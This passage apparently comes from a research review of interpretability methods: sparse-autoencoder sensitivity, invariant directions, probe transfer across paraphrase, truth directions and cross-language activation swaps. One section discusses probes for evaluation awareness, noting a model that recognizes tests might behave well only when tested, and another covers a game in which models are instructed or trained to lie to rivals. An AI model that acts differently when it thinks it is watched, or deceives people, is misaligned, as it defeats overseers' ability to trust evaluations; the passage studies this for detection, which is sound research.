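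The same problem affects the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose. They trained SAEs to keep a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors on its paraphrase, and rare features' sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555. They also measured how much of a text's active set stayed active on its own paraphrase and on a paraphrase of another text. The figure for its own paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between the two grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so most of the improvement seems to come from features staying active more often in general. In Gemma 2 9B, the remedy had no clear effect on sensitivity. Huang and colleagues call sensitivity "a reliability probe, not a semantic oracle", since a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

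### Directions that separate meaning from wording

Dasgupta and colleagues put both halves of the definition into one calculation. They took the residual stream at the last token of each text and called it $z$. For an original text and each of its $n$ paraphrases they computed the difference $\Delta z^{\mathrm{sp}}$ ("semantic-preserving"), and for each of $m$ texts with a changed meaning the difference $\Delta z^{\mathrm{sc}}$ ("semantic-changing"). Two matrices summarize these differences:

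$$S_{\mathrm{sp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta z_i^{\mathrm{sp}} (\Delta z_i^{\mathrm{sp}})^\top, \qquad S_{\mathrm{sc}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta z_j^{\mathrm{sc}} (\Delta z_j^{\mathrm{sc}})^\top$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S_{\mathrm{sp}} v$ is the average squared distance that a paraphrase moves the activation along $v$, and $v^\top S_{\mathrm{sc}} v$ is the same for a change of meaning. The best directions are those with the highest ratio of the second to the first. They are the solutions of a generalized eigenvalue problem,

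$$S_{\mathrm{sc}}\, v = \lambda\, S_{\mathrm{sp}}\, v, \qquad \lambda = \frac{v^\top S_{\mathrm{sc}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\mathrm{sp}}\, v}$$

A constant direction has zero in both places, so it gains nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues normally kept the 32 directions with the largest $\lambda$. The part of the activation within these directions is the invariant part, and the rest is the nuisance part. They did this separately for each of their 1,400 groups of sentences, in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They used half of each group to find the directions and the other half to test them. The invariant directions were clearest in the middle and later layers. Only 1% to 2% of the squared distance between two groups' average activations lay outside them.

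Dasgupta and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the output. They kept one part of a text's activation, replaced the other with the corresponding part from a donor text, and let the model finish its computation. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. When they replaced the invariant part, donors with a changed meaning had 8 to 10 times the effect of paraphrase donors in every model (0.337–0.427 against 0.034–0.052). Donors from a different group had an even larger effect, about 0.98. They consider these results consistent with a causal role for the invariant directions.

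The small effect of the paraphrase donors is weak evidence because the method nearly guarantees it. The method selects the directions in which paraphrases move the activation least relative to changes of meaning. If those directions stay invariant on new paraphrases, the donor's invariant part is almost the same as the original's, so swapping them changes little. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. A direction with $\lambda = 9$ would therefore give roughly nine times the effect for a changed meaning as for a paraphrase, even if the output were no more sensitive to that direction than to any other.

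The test needs a control matched for the size of the change to the activation. One option is to scale the paraphrase difference up to the length of the changed-meaning difference, and another is to move the activation the same distance in a random direction. The appendices repeat the swaps with 1, 10 and 32 directions, at additional layers and on reasoning problems, but they report neither control. The changed-meaning swaps do establish that at least some of the invariant directions affect the output.

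The results of swapping the nuisance part are harder to reconcile with the criterion. With paraphrase donors, these swaps gave a KL divergence of 0.118 to 0.149, about three times the effect of swapping the invariant part. Dasgupta and colleagues think that some meaning remains in the nuisance part. Another explanation is that wording should influence the next token, since a model may continue differently after a question than after an instruction with the same content. A separate analysis of all 1,400 groups found nuisance effects of only about 0.01 or less, and larger effects from the invariant part throughout. But it covers layers 3, 5 and 8, while the higher figures come from the four layers with the largest $\lambda$, and the effects of these swaps grow with depth.

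The directions were also found from very little data. Each group supplied only ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning, in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, so in nearly every direction the paraphrases do not move the activation at all. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to $S_{\mathrm{sp}}$ to avoid dividing by zero, but $\lambda$ will still be huge for any such direction in which a change of meaning moves the activation. A large $\lambda$ is therefore easy to get, and the tests on the other half of each group are much stronger evidence. Ten changes of meaning can also give at most ten directions with a $\lambda$ above zero, so at least 22 of the 32 are arbitrary. This may be why using 10 directions or 32 made little difference.

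### An example with three coordinates

A small invented case shows how the method can go wrong even with perfect data. Suppose a model's activation has three coordinates, for the sentiment of a product review, its wording and its topic, and that the output depends on only two of them:

$$y = \text{sentiment} + 0.5 \times \text{wording}$$

Let paraphrases change the wording a lot and the other two hardly at all, and let changes of meaning affect all three. With $S_{\mathrm{sp}} = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 2, 0.1)$ and $S_{\mathrm{sc}} = \mathrm{diag}(4, 2, 4)$, each $\lambda$ is just the ratio of two numbers:

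| Coordinate | Squared change under paraphrase | Squared change with new meaning | $\lambda$ | Effect on $y$ per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Wording | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Topic | 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 0 |

A researcher who followed the invariance criterion would be wrong about two of the three coordinates. Topic scores as high as sentiment, but altering it does not change the output. Wording affects the output even though it fails the test.

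Swapping would not reveal the mistake. The invariant part here is sentiment and topic together. A paraphrase donor changes sentiment by 0.1 in squared terms, so $y$ changes by 0.1, and a donor with a new meaning changes it by 4. Swapping the wording changes $y$ by $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$ with either donor. The results from the nine models follow the same order:

| Part replaced | Donor | Squared change in $y$ in the example | KL divergence in the nine models |
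|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Paraphrase | 0.1 | 0.034–0.052 |
| Invariant | Changed meaning | 4 | 0.337–0.427 |
| Nuisance | Paraphrase | 0.5 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Nuisance | Changed meaning | 0.5 | 0.109–0.138 |

The swap results are what one would expect if half of the invariant part were inert in real models, though the match does not prove that it is. In the example, swapping topic and sentiment separately would settle the question, but that requires knowing which direction is which. The method cannot tell them apart because they have the same $\lambda$, so any mixture of them, such as the direction halfway between, also has a $\lambda$ of 40.

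### Why invariance recovers a block of factors

A theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that the same limit holds for far more powerful methods. In their setting, an input is $x = f(c, s)$, where $c$ stands for the content factors, which no alteration changes, and $s$ for the style factors. The theorem has four main assumptions.

1. The function $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the input fully determines its hidden factors.
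2. The factors vary continuously, and almost every combination of them is possible.
3. An altered input $\tilde{x}$ has exactly the same content as the original.
4. Every style factor has some chance of changing, though not necessarily by itself, and can then take any value near its old one.

Now train a network $g$ that has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, to minimize

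$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term penalizes any difference between the outputs for an input and its altered version. The entropy $H$ is largest when the outputs spread evenly over all possible values, so subtracting it rules out the constant solution. The two terms correspond to the two halves of the definition of invariance. The theorem is that, with unlimited data and perfect training, $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the outputs contain all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content implies.

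The proof has three steps. First, some function of the content alone makes the first term zero and the entropy as large as possible, so any other best solution must do both. Second, such a solution cannot depend on a style factor, because that factor sometimes changes (by the fourth assumption), and the output would then change with it and make the first term positive. Third, a smooth function that spreads the content evenly over all possible outputs cannot map different contents to the same output, so it must be invertible.

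The theorem guarantees that a network recovers the content block as a whole, but not that it separates the factors within it. If sentiment and topic are both content, the network could output them separately or output two mixtures from which both can be recovered. Both kinds of output stay the same under the alterations and can be spread evenly, so training does not favor either.

Text fits these assumptions poorly. Words are discrete, and many paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which violates the third assumption. The number of content factors is also unknown. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave a network too few outputs, it learned a mixture of part of the content. When they gave it too many, it used the extra outputs to encode style. Choosing 32 directions for a language model carries a similar risk.

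In their experiments on artificial data with five content and five style factors, the trained network kept nearly all of the content, as the theorem predicts. When all the factors were independent of each other, a regression on the network's outputs explained only about 7% of the variation in style. Correlations within the content factors and within the style factors raised the figure to 37%. When style also partly depended on content, and so could be partly predicted from it, the figure was 80%. Being able to predict style from a feature therefore doesn't show that the feature is sensitive to style changes.

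The second warning comes from rendered images of seven kinds of object. Cropping an image does not change the kind of object it shows, so the kind should count as content. But when a network was trained with small crops alone, its outputs could be used to predict the background color perfectly and the kind of object no better than guessing. When color distortion was added to the crops, the outputs could be used to identify the object every time and contained almost nothing about the background. The network had learned the easiest property that cropping preserved, and it learned the kind of object only when color was no longer reliable.

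Adding other kinds of alteration can also divide the content block. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend the theorem to several views of the same situation that each depend on only some of the hidden factors. They prove that the information shared by any group of views is recoverable up to a smooth invertible function, so different groups of views isolate different, smaller blocks. For the product reviews, the equivalent is adding rewrites that change the topic but keep the sentiment, such as turning a complaint about a kettle into an equally angry one about a lamp. If these make up half of the rewrites in $S_{\mathrm{sp}}$ and change the topic as much as a new meaning does, topic's $\lambda$ falls from 40 to about 2 while sentiment's stays at 40, so the method can now distinguish the two. Wording still has the lowest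 $\lambda$, although it affects the output.

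## Probes under paraphrase and format change

A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents sentiment or truth usually trains a probe on labeled texts and checks whether it still works on rewritten ones. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ until texts with the property score higher than texts without it. The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed, so the score still distinguishes the two kinds of text, but with the wrong sign.

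A probe transfers across a rewrite if its AUROC stays high on the rewritten texts while $w$ and $b$ stay fixed. Training a new probe on the rewritten texts is a different test. Suppose a probe separates English prompts about opposites from those about plurals, but gets an AUROC of 0.5 on the French versions. If a new probe trained on French prompts gets 1, the information is present in French, and the English probe relied on a direction that works in English but not in French. If the new probe also gets 0.5, a linear probe cannot find the information at that layer with that much training data.

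If a probe transfers successfully, one direction separates the classes in both versions. That direction may still track a nuisance feature, because any nuisance feature that the rewrite leaves unchanged will transfer too.

### Accurate probes that measure different things

A small example from Klein shows why accuracy cannot reveal what a probe's score contains. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $\alpha = 0.8$ they are:

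| Service | Food | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.8 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.8 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Under $s_2$, every review with good service scores at least 1 and every other review at most 0.8, so both scores have an AUROC of 1 for service. But if someone changes only the opinion of the food, $s_1$ stays the same and $s_2$ changes by 0.8. Ordinary paraphrases would not expose this difference either, because they preserve both opinions, so both scores would pass.

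Correlated data make accuracy even less informative. In the most correlated of Klein's datasets, service and food agree in 90% of the reviews in each class. A probe that responded only to the food would rank 81% of pairs correctly and tie on another 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 for service.

Klein therefore measured sensitivity to the nuisance directly, with edits meant to change nothing else:

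$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in } s \text{ when an edit flips } N}{\text{mean } s \text{ when } T=1 \; - \; \text{mean } s \text{ when } T=0}$$

The two means in the denominator come from data in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. A positive sign means the score moved in the direction the training correlation would suggest. For $s_2$, the result is exactly $\alpha$. A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and a value of 1 means they move it as far as changing the target would.

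For each of four settings and two models, Klein built 70 probes that differed in layer, training method and regularization. The table gives the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among probes trained on the 90% data that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
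| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Use of "I", "my" or "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In the surgeon setting, almost all the probes were equally accurate, yet changing the gender moved some of them over four times as far as others in Qwen. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 and changed sign between settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target does not show that it ignores other features either. All the most accurate service probes responded fully to edits of the service opinion, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A probe can therefore meet one part of the definition of invariance, changing when the meaning changes, without meeting the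 other, staying the same when the meaning does.

The two product-review settings show that the sensitivity came mainly from the correlation that Klein had put into the training data. In natural reviews, the first person is about equally common in complaints and praise (66% and 68%), whereas negation is about twice as common in complaints. Probes that had inherited the associations of ordinary text would therefore depend more on negation, but these probes depended more on the first person.

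Removing that correlation mostly solved the problem. With balanced training data, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero in three settings, but it reached 0.28 in Qwen on the restaurant reviews. Each food edit to those reviews still moved a typical probe's score by 0.25, but some scores moved up and some down, so the shifts largely canceled out in the average. This is partly because the activation directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and balanced examples do not fully separate two properties that the model represents along overlapping directions.

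Researchers who cannot collect balanced data can still choose better probes. Klein's most effective method was to remove the nuisance direction before training and then pick the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree. In Qwen, this lowered sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.34 and to gender from 0.22 to 0.03, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.01. This method requires labels for the nuisance.

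### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests could behave well only during tests. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from user chats, but benchmarks have distinctive layouts, so the probe might separate the two by layout alone.

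Devbunova's design crosses layout with context, and the ordinary requests she rewrote in test layouts are one of its four cells. For ordinary requests, she used opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats. For tests in free form, she used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. She trained one probe only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chats, and the other, the paired probe, on all four cells. The figures are the share of prompts each probe classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

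| Prompts | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in their own layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in a test layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe mostly detected layout. Rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without a test layout, had almost no effect, so formality does not explain the errors. The figures were nearly the same at the other layers.

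The paired probe may have learned which dataset a text came from rather than the context, as Devbunova concludes. All the ordinary requests in its data, rewritten or not, originated in ShareGPT, and all the tests came from four benchmarks. She evaluated it on a held-out fifth of the same pool, so a probe that recognized the typical subjects and phrasing of ShareGPT users would have done just as well. The MuTual result also suggests this, because the probe classified the first line of every dialogue as a test. Without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, a first line sets no task, so it is hard to see what besides its origin would mark it as a test.

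Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that check whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. This would be expected if the paired probe had learned to recognize its own four benchmarks. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a harmful request in a benchmark can read just like one from a malicious user, and the model may have no way to tell them apart. A better check would leave one whole benchmark and one whole source of chats out of the probes' training data.

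Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction without using benchmarks, from 16 pairs of prompts in which one announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At its best layer, this direction separated user chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Such transfer from explicit announcements to texts without them is more impressive than transfer between benchmarks, but the test still compared a benchmark with user chats, so layout could have contributed. Across the benchmark prompts, the direction's correlation with a rating of how openly the answer mentioned being tested stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, which left little to predict.

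There are also many ways to announce an evaluation, and the method does not specify which to use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six texts that frame a task as an evaluation and six that frame it as ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation text with each ordinary-use text gave 36 contrasts around the same tasks. For each contrast, the direction is the average activation under one framing minus the average under the other.

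Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Of the variance in direction, 27.3% was common to all pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary one. The 0.37 therefore seems to overstate the agreement somewhat, because it includes comparisons between pairs that share a framing. Directions from pairs with no framing in common should have a cosine of only about 0.27.

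That is still far more than chance, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. So the framings share something, which could be the idea of being evaluated. But most of any one probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts that produced it. Adding tasks does not help, because a single task already gives nearly the same direction as the full set.

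The choice of ordinary framing can change which models appear more aware of being evaluated. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël used three contrasts with the same evaluation framing but different ordinary framings, and got correlations with size of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of all 36 contrasts, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. A correlation over four models normally means little, but the trend for a given contrast was reproducible on separate halves of the test items, so noise is not the main reason for the disagreement. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

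The test items came from a published set in which the "testing" half consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" half of real user requests. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in each item easily separated the two halves, with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with randomly flipped labels, which removes any information about evaluation. On average, these directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the scores published for four models, partly because the published method reports the best layer, which can score well by chance. A score on this set is therefore poor evidence that models represent evaluation, though these results don't show that they fail to.

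### The dispute over truth directions

Truth has the longest record of transfer tests of any property. A truth direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which true statements differ from false ones. Researchers have disagreed about whether models have one such direction or many.

Some probes transfer to quite different sentences, which is evidence for a single direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and to questions with proposed answers. They transferred to negated statements on four of the six topics in that model, on none in the older Llama-2-7B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so more capable models seem to have a more consistent direction. The same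 probes trained on a network with random weights scored only 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 in the real model, so the direction comes from the model's training.

However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success in these logical tests, which is a very low bar. Their practical demonstration better shows the size of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. Among the 80% of answers that the probe accepted, 64% were correct.

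Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, released the same month. They trained a probe on each of seven question-answering tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred badly, except between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions. A probe trained on six tasks also did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes closed the gap.

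"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 is a substantial overlap. They also found that sparse probes, which use only a few dimensions, relied on mostly different dimensions for different tasks. But if several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe may pick any of them, so two probes can use different dimensions to read the same information.

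The two teams also measured different properties. Bao and colleagues' training labels recorded whether a statement in the input was true, while Azizian and colleagues' recorded whether the model's own answer was correct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) treats these as separate lines of research. A probe for correct answers could succeed by detecting how the model arrived at its answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, and that some false answers arise from learned associations in much the same way as factual ones. If so, recall confounds any probe of this kind, and its connection with correctness will vary from task to task.

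### Is it the probe or the representation that fails?

When a probe fails to transfer, the problem could be the probe or the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this by training new probes on every rewritten version. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated the statements, and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. AUROC fell as the rewritten text became less predictable for the model, and translation lowered it more than the text's predictability would suggest. It also declined on three other datasets and in most of the ten models.

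Negation, by contrast, hardly affected the new nonlinear probes, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. So the information is still present when a statement is negated, and the earlier probes used the wrong direction to extract it.

Haller and colleagues take the other declines as evidence that the model's knowledge itself depends on familiar wording. This is plausible, because the model's own judgments of whether a statement was true got worse even faster than the probes did. But some rewrites may have changed or obscured the facts being stated. A statement may no longer be clearly true or false once a typo has garbled the name of a city, and machine translation makes mistakes too. Haller and colleagues also found that probes declined just as fast on questions that the model answered correctly. The model had answered the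 original questions, though, so this does not show that it could still answer the rewritten ones.

Probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, and experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that this depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 on. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A direction that tracks whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern, because a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the probe began to rank both kinds of statement correctly. Whether a researcher concludes that the model has a general truth direction would therefore depend on whether they looked only at layer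 7 or at later layers.

Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the probe's direction almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. For arithmetic and counting, the two directions were more alike in the last layers. Probes also failed on harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A newly trained probe scored 0.82 on the five-city claims, so the information was again present.

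Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the dispute in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics and facts about fictional worlds, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes transferred well between these kinds but failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Yet one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The researchers conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, so failed transfer does not show that the general one is missing.

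They also propose a better measure of whether two probes agree. The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, but in their data the activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Their version weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations on the test texts:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

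The correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This makes sense because the probe trained on those texts ranks them almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with its scores should do well too. The result means that low ordinary cosines, such as those between the seven question-answering tasks, are weak evidence of separate representations.

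A probe trained jointly on several kinds of text can succeed even if the model represents truth separately in each. Suppose a model marks truth in statements about cities along a direction $u_1$ and truth in sycophantic conversations along an orthogonal direction $u_2$, and that activations along each direction are constant in the other kind of text. A probe trained only on cities will learn $u_1$ and score 0.5, or chance, on sycophancy. A probe trained on both will learn $u_1 + u_2$ and rank everything correctly. This may be close to what happened with the seven tasks, where adding up the separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data.

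To distinguish a shared code from a sum of separate ones, researchers have to test the joint probe on a kind of text absent from its training data. Azizian and colleagues did this and found poor transfer. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples of the kinds of text it was trained on. They therefore showed that one direction can be used to read truth in all these settings, but the model might not treat truth as one property. They raise this possibility themselves, because steering along the general direction slightly worsened factual answers, while steering along most of the specific directions improved them.

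### When two properties have the same labels

A probe can also fail because its training data does not determine what it should measure. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations to detect the true value therefore has the same labels and weights as one trained to detect the required answer.

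With a rival, the required answer is the opposite of the truth. A score that ranks the truth correctly in a fraction $a$ of pairs therefore ranks the required answer correctly in $1 - a$, so the probe's two AUROCs add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the low score does not show that training had removed the truth from them.

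The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu does not attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The experiment still shows that the value was available all along.

Training a new probe for each version, the remedy that Haller and colleagues used, can also mislead. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. New probes trained on allies for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, as if some wordings had reversed the representation of truth. A single probe trained on allies under a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the wording where the two methods differed most, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. New probes show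 what a linear classifier can extract from each version, but a change in their results may come from the fitting rather than the model.

### What follows for decodability

These results show that whether a probe can decode information depends on the model, the layer, the texts and how the probe was trained. A failure to transfer is first a failure of the probe, and many of the failures above disappeared with a later layer, new training data or a different mixture of examples. Failure is evidence about the model only when new probes of several kinds also fail on rewrites shown to preserve the facts. Even then, the information may be at another token position or in a form that those probes cannot read.

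A probe that succeeds across rewrites may still detect information the model doesn't use. Both Klein and Bao et al. acknowledge this limit of their own probes, and choosing the rewrites more carefully would not remove it. In the earlier example with three coordinates, a probe for topic could transfer across every paraphrase with an AUROC near 1, even though topic has no effect on the output.

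## Swapping internal states between languages

Researchers can test whether a model's later layers treat an English state and a French one as the same by replacing one with the other and letting the model finish its computation. Translation suits these experiments because researchers know in advance what the model should output for every combination of word and language.

### What a swap tests

Let $F_c(a)$ be the model's next-token probabilities when it processes a context $c$ with the activation $a$ at a chosen layer and position. Two activations $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable in that context if $F_c(a)$ and $F_c(b)$ agree on the output under study. They need to agree only on that output, because replacing an English state with a French one may preserve the concept but change the language of the answer.

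Neither similarity nor interchangeability strictly implies the other. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but later layers that read only the second number will treat them as opposites. Those layers will treat (10, 1) and (−10, 1) alike, although their cosine similarity is −0.98. Interchangeability is stronger evidence about what the model uses because it depends on what later layers do with an activation.

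If later layers don't use an activation, any replacement leaves the output unchanged, so a feature that has no effect on the output passes the test. A more convincing test is to insert the state for a different concept and check that the output changes to that concept, in the language of the prompt that received the state.

### Translating an averaged concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran swaps of this sort on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word without its translation. When the sixth word in an English-to-French prompt is "cloud", the model should continue with "nu", the first token of "nuage". To count synonyms too, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all valid translations.

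The exploratory experiment used 200 pairs of translation prompts. For example, a source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and its target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". For each pair, the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt was copied into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the swap | Most likely output |
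|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The state at the last token therefore determines the output language from about layer 12, but doesn't carry the concept until about four layers later. If the state is swapped between those points, the model translates the word from its own prompt into the other prompt's language.

Dumas and colleagues considered two possible explanations. The model might represent concept and language independently and would then need one routine per output language to turn a concept into a word. Or it might represent "book, in German" as a unit and would then need a separate routine for every pair of languages.

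To decide between them, they moved the swap to the last token of the word that the model has to translate, and overwrote its state at a chosen layer and all later ones. With the German state for "book" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, provided the swap began no later than layer 15. Both explanations predict this. They then replaced the single German state with an average over five prompts about the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

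$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging a concept's internal states across five languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. This fits the view that the model represents concept and language separately, since the average would then keep the concept and blur only the language. If concept and language formed a unit, the average would mix five different representations, which would not fit a translation routine specific to one pair of languages, and translation should get worse.

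Independence can explain the improvement if each state contains a slightly faulty copy of $z_C$, because faults that differ between languages partly cancel in the average. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words brought no gain, so averaging alone is not enough to produce the improvement. Averaging across languages also helped in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

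The experiment does not exclude a milder form of entanglement, in which each state also has a part specific to one concept in one language, such as associations that the German word has and the Spanish one lacks. Averaging would shrink that part just as it shrinks the faults. So the result establishes only that a shared part exists and that the model can translate from it. Dumas and colleagues leave open that concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

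Another weakness is that Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average included a state for the word the model was supposed to produce. This may explain some of the gain.

### A stricter retest

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested 26 training checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model EuroLLM on 398 nouns, averaging over up to 42 language pairs. They also scored whole words, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. The main result held without the leaked word. For most language pairs, the model translated from the average at least as accurately as it did normally, starting early in training.

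However, their reading of the errors suggests that the improvement need not reflect a clearer grasp of the concept. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Translating normally, the model produced "avocado", but with the average it produced the expected "attorney". It also stopped copying the French "tour" into English and wrote "tower". An average over many languages specifies the intended concept better than one ambiguous word does, so the model had a better input. The same could be true of Dumas and colleagues' result. Their control with five German-to-Italian prompts would not reveal this, because repeating an ambiguous German word leaves it ambiguous.

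In the retest, gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which had the least training data of the three. With French or Spanish input, outputs for the least frequent words were wrong more often with the average than without it. But native speakers who examined the outputs found more near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than complete failures. So even when the swap produces the wrong word, it usually transfers some of the meaning.

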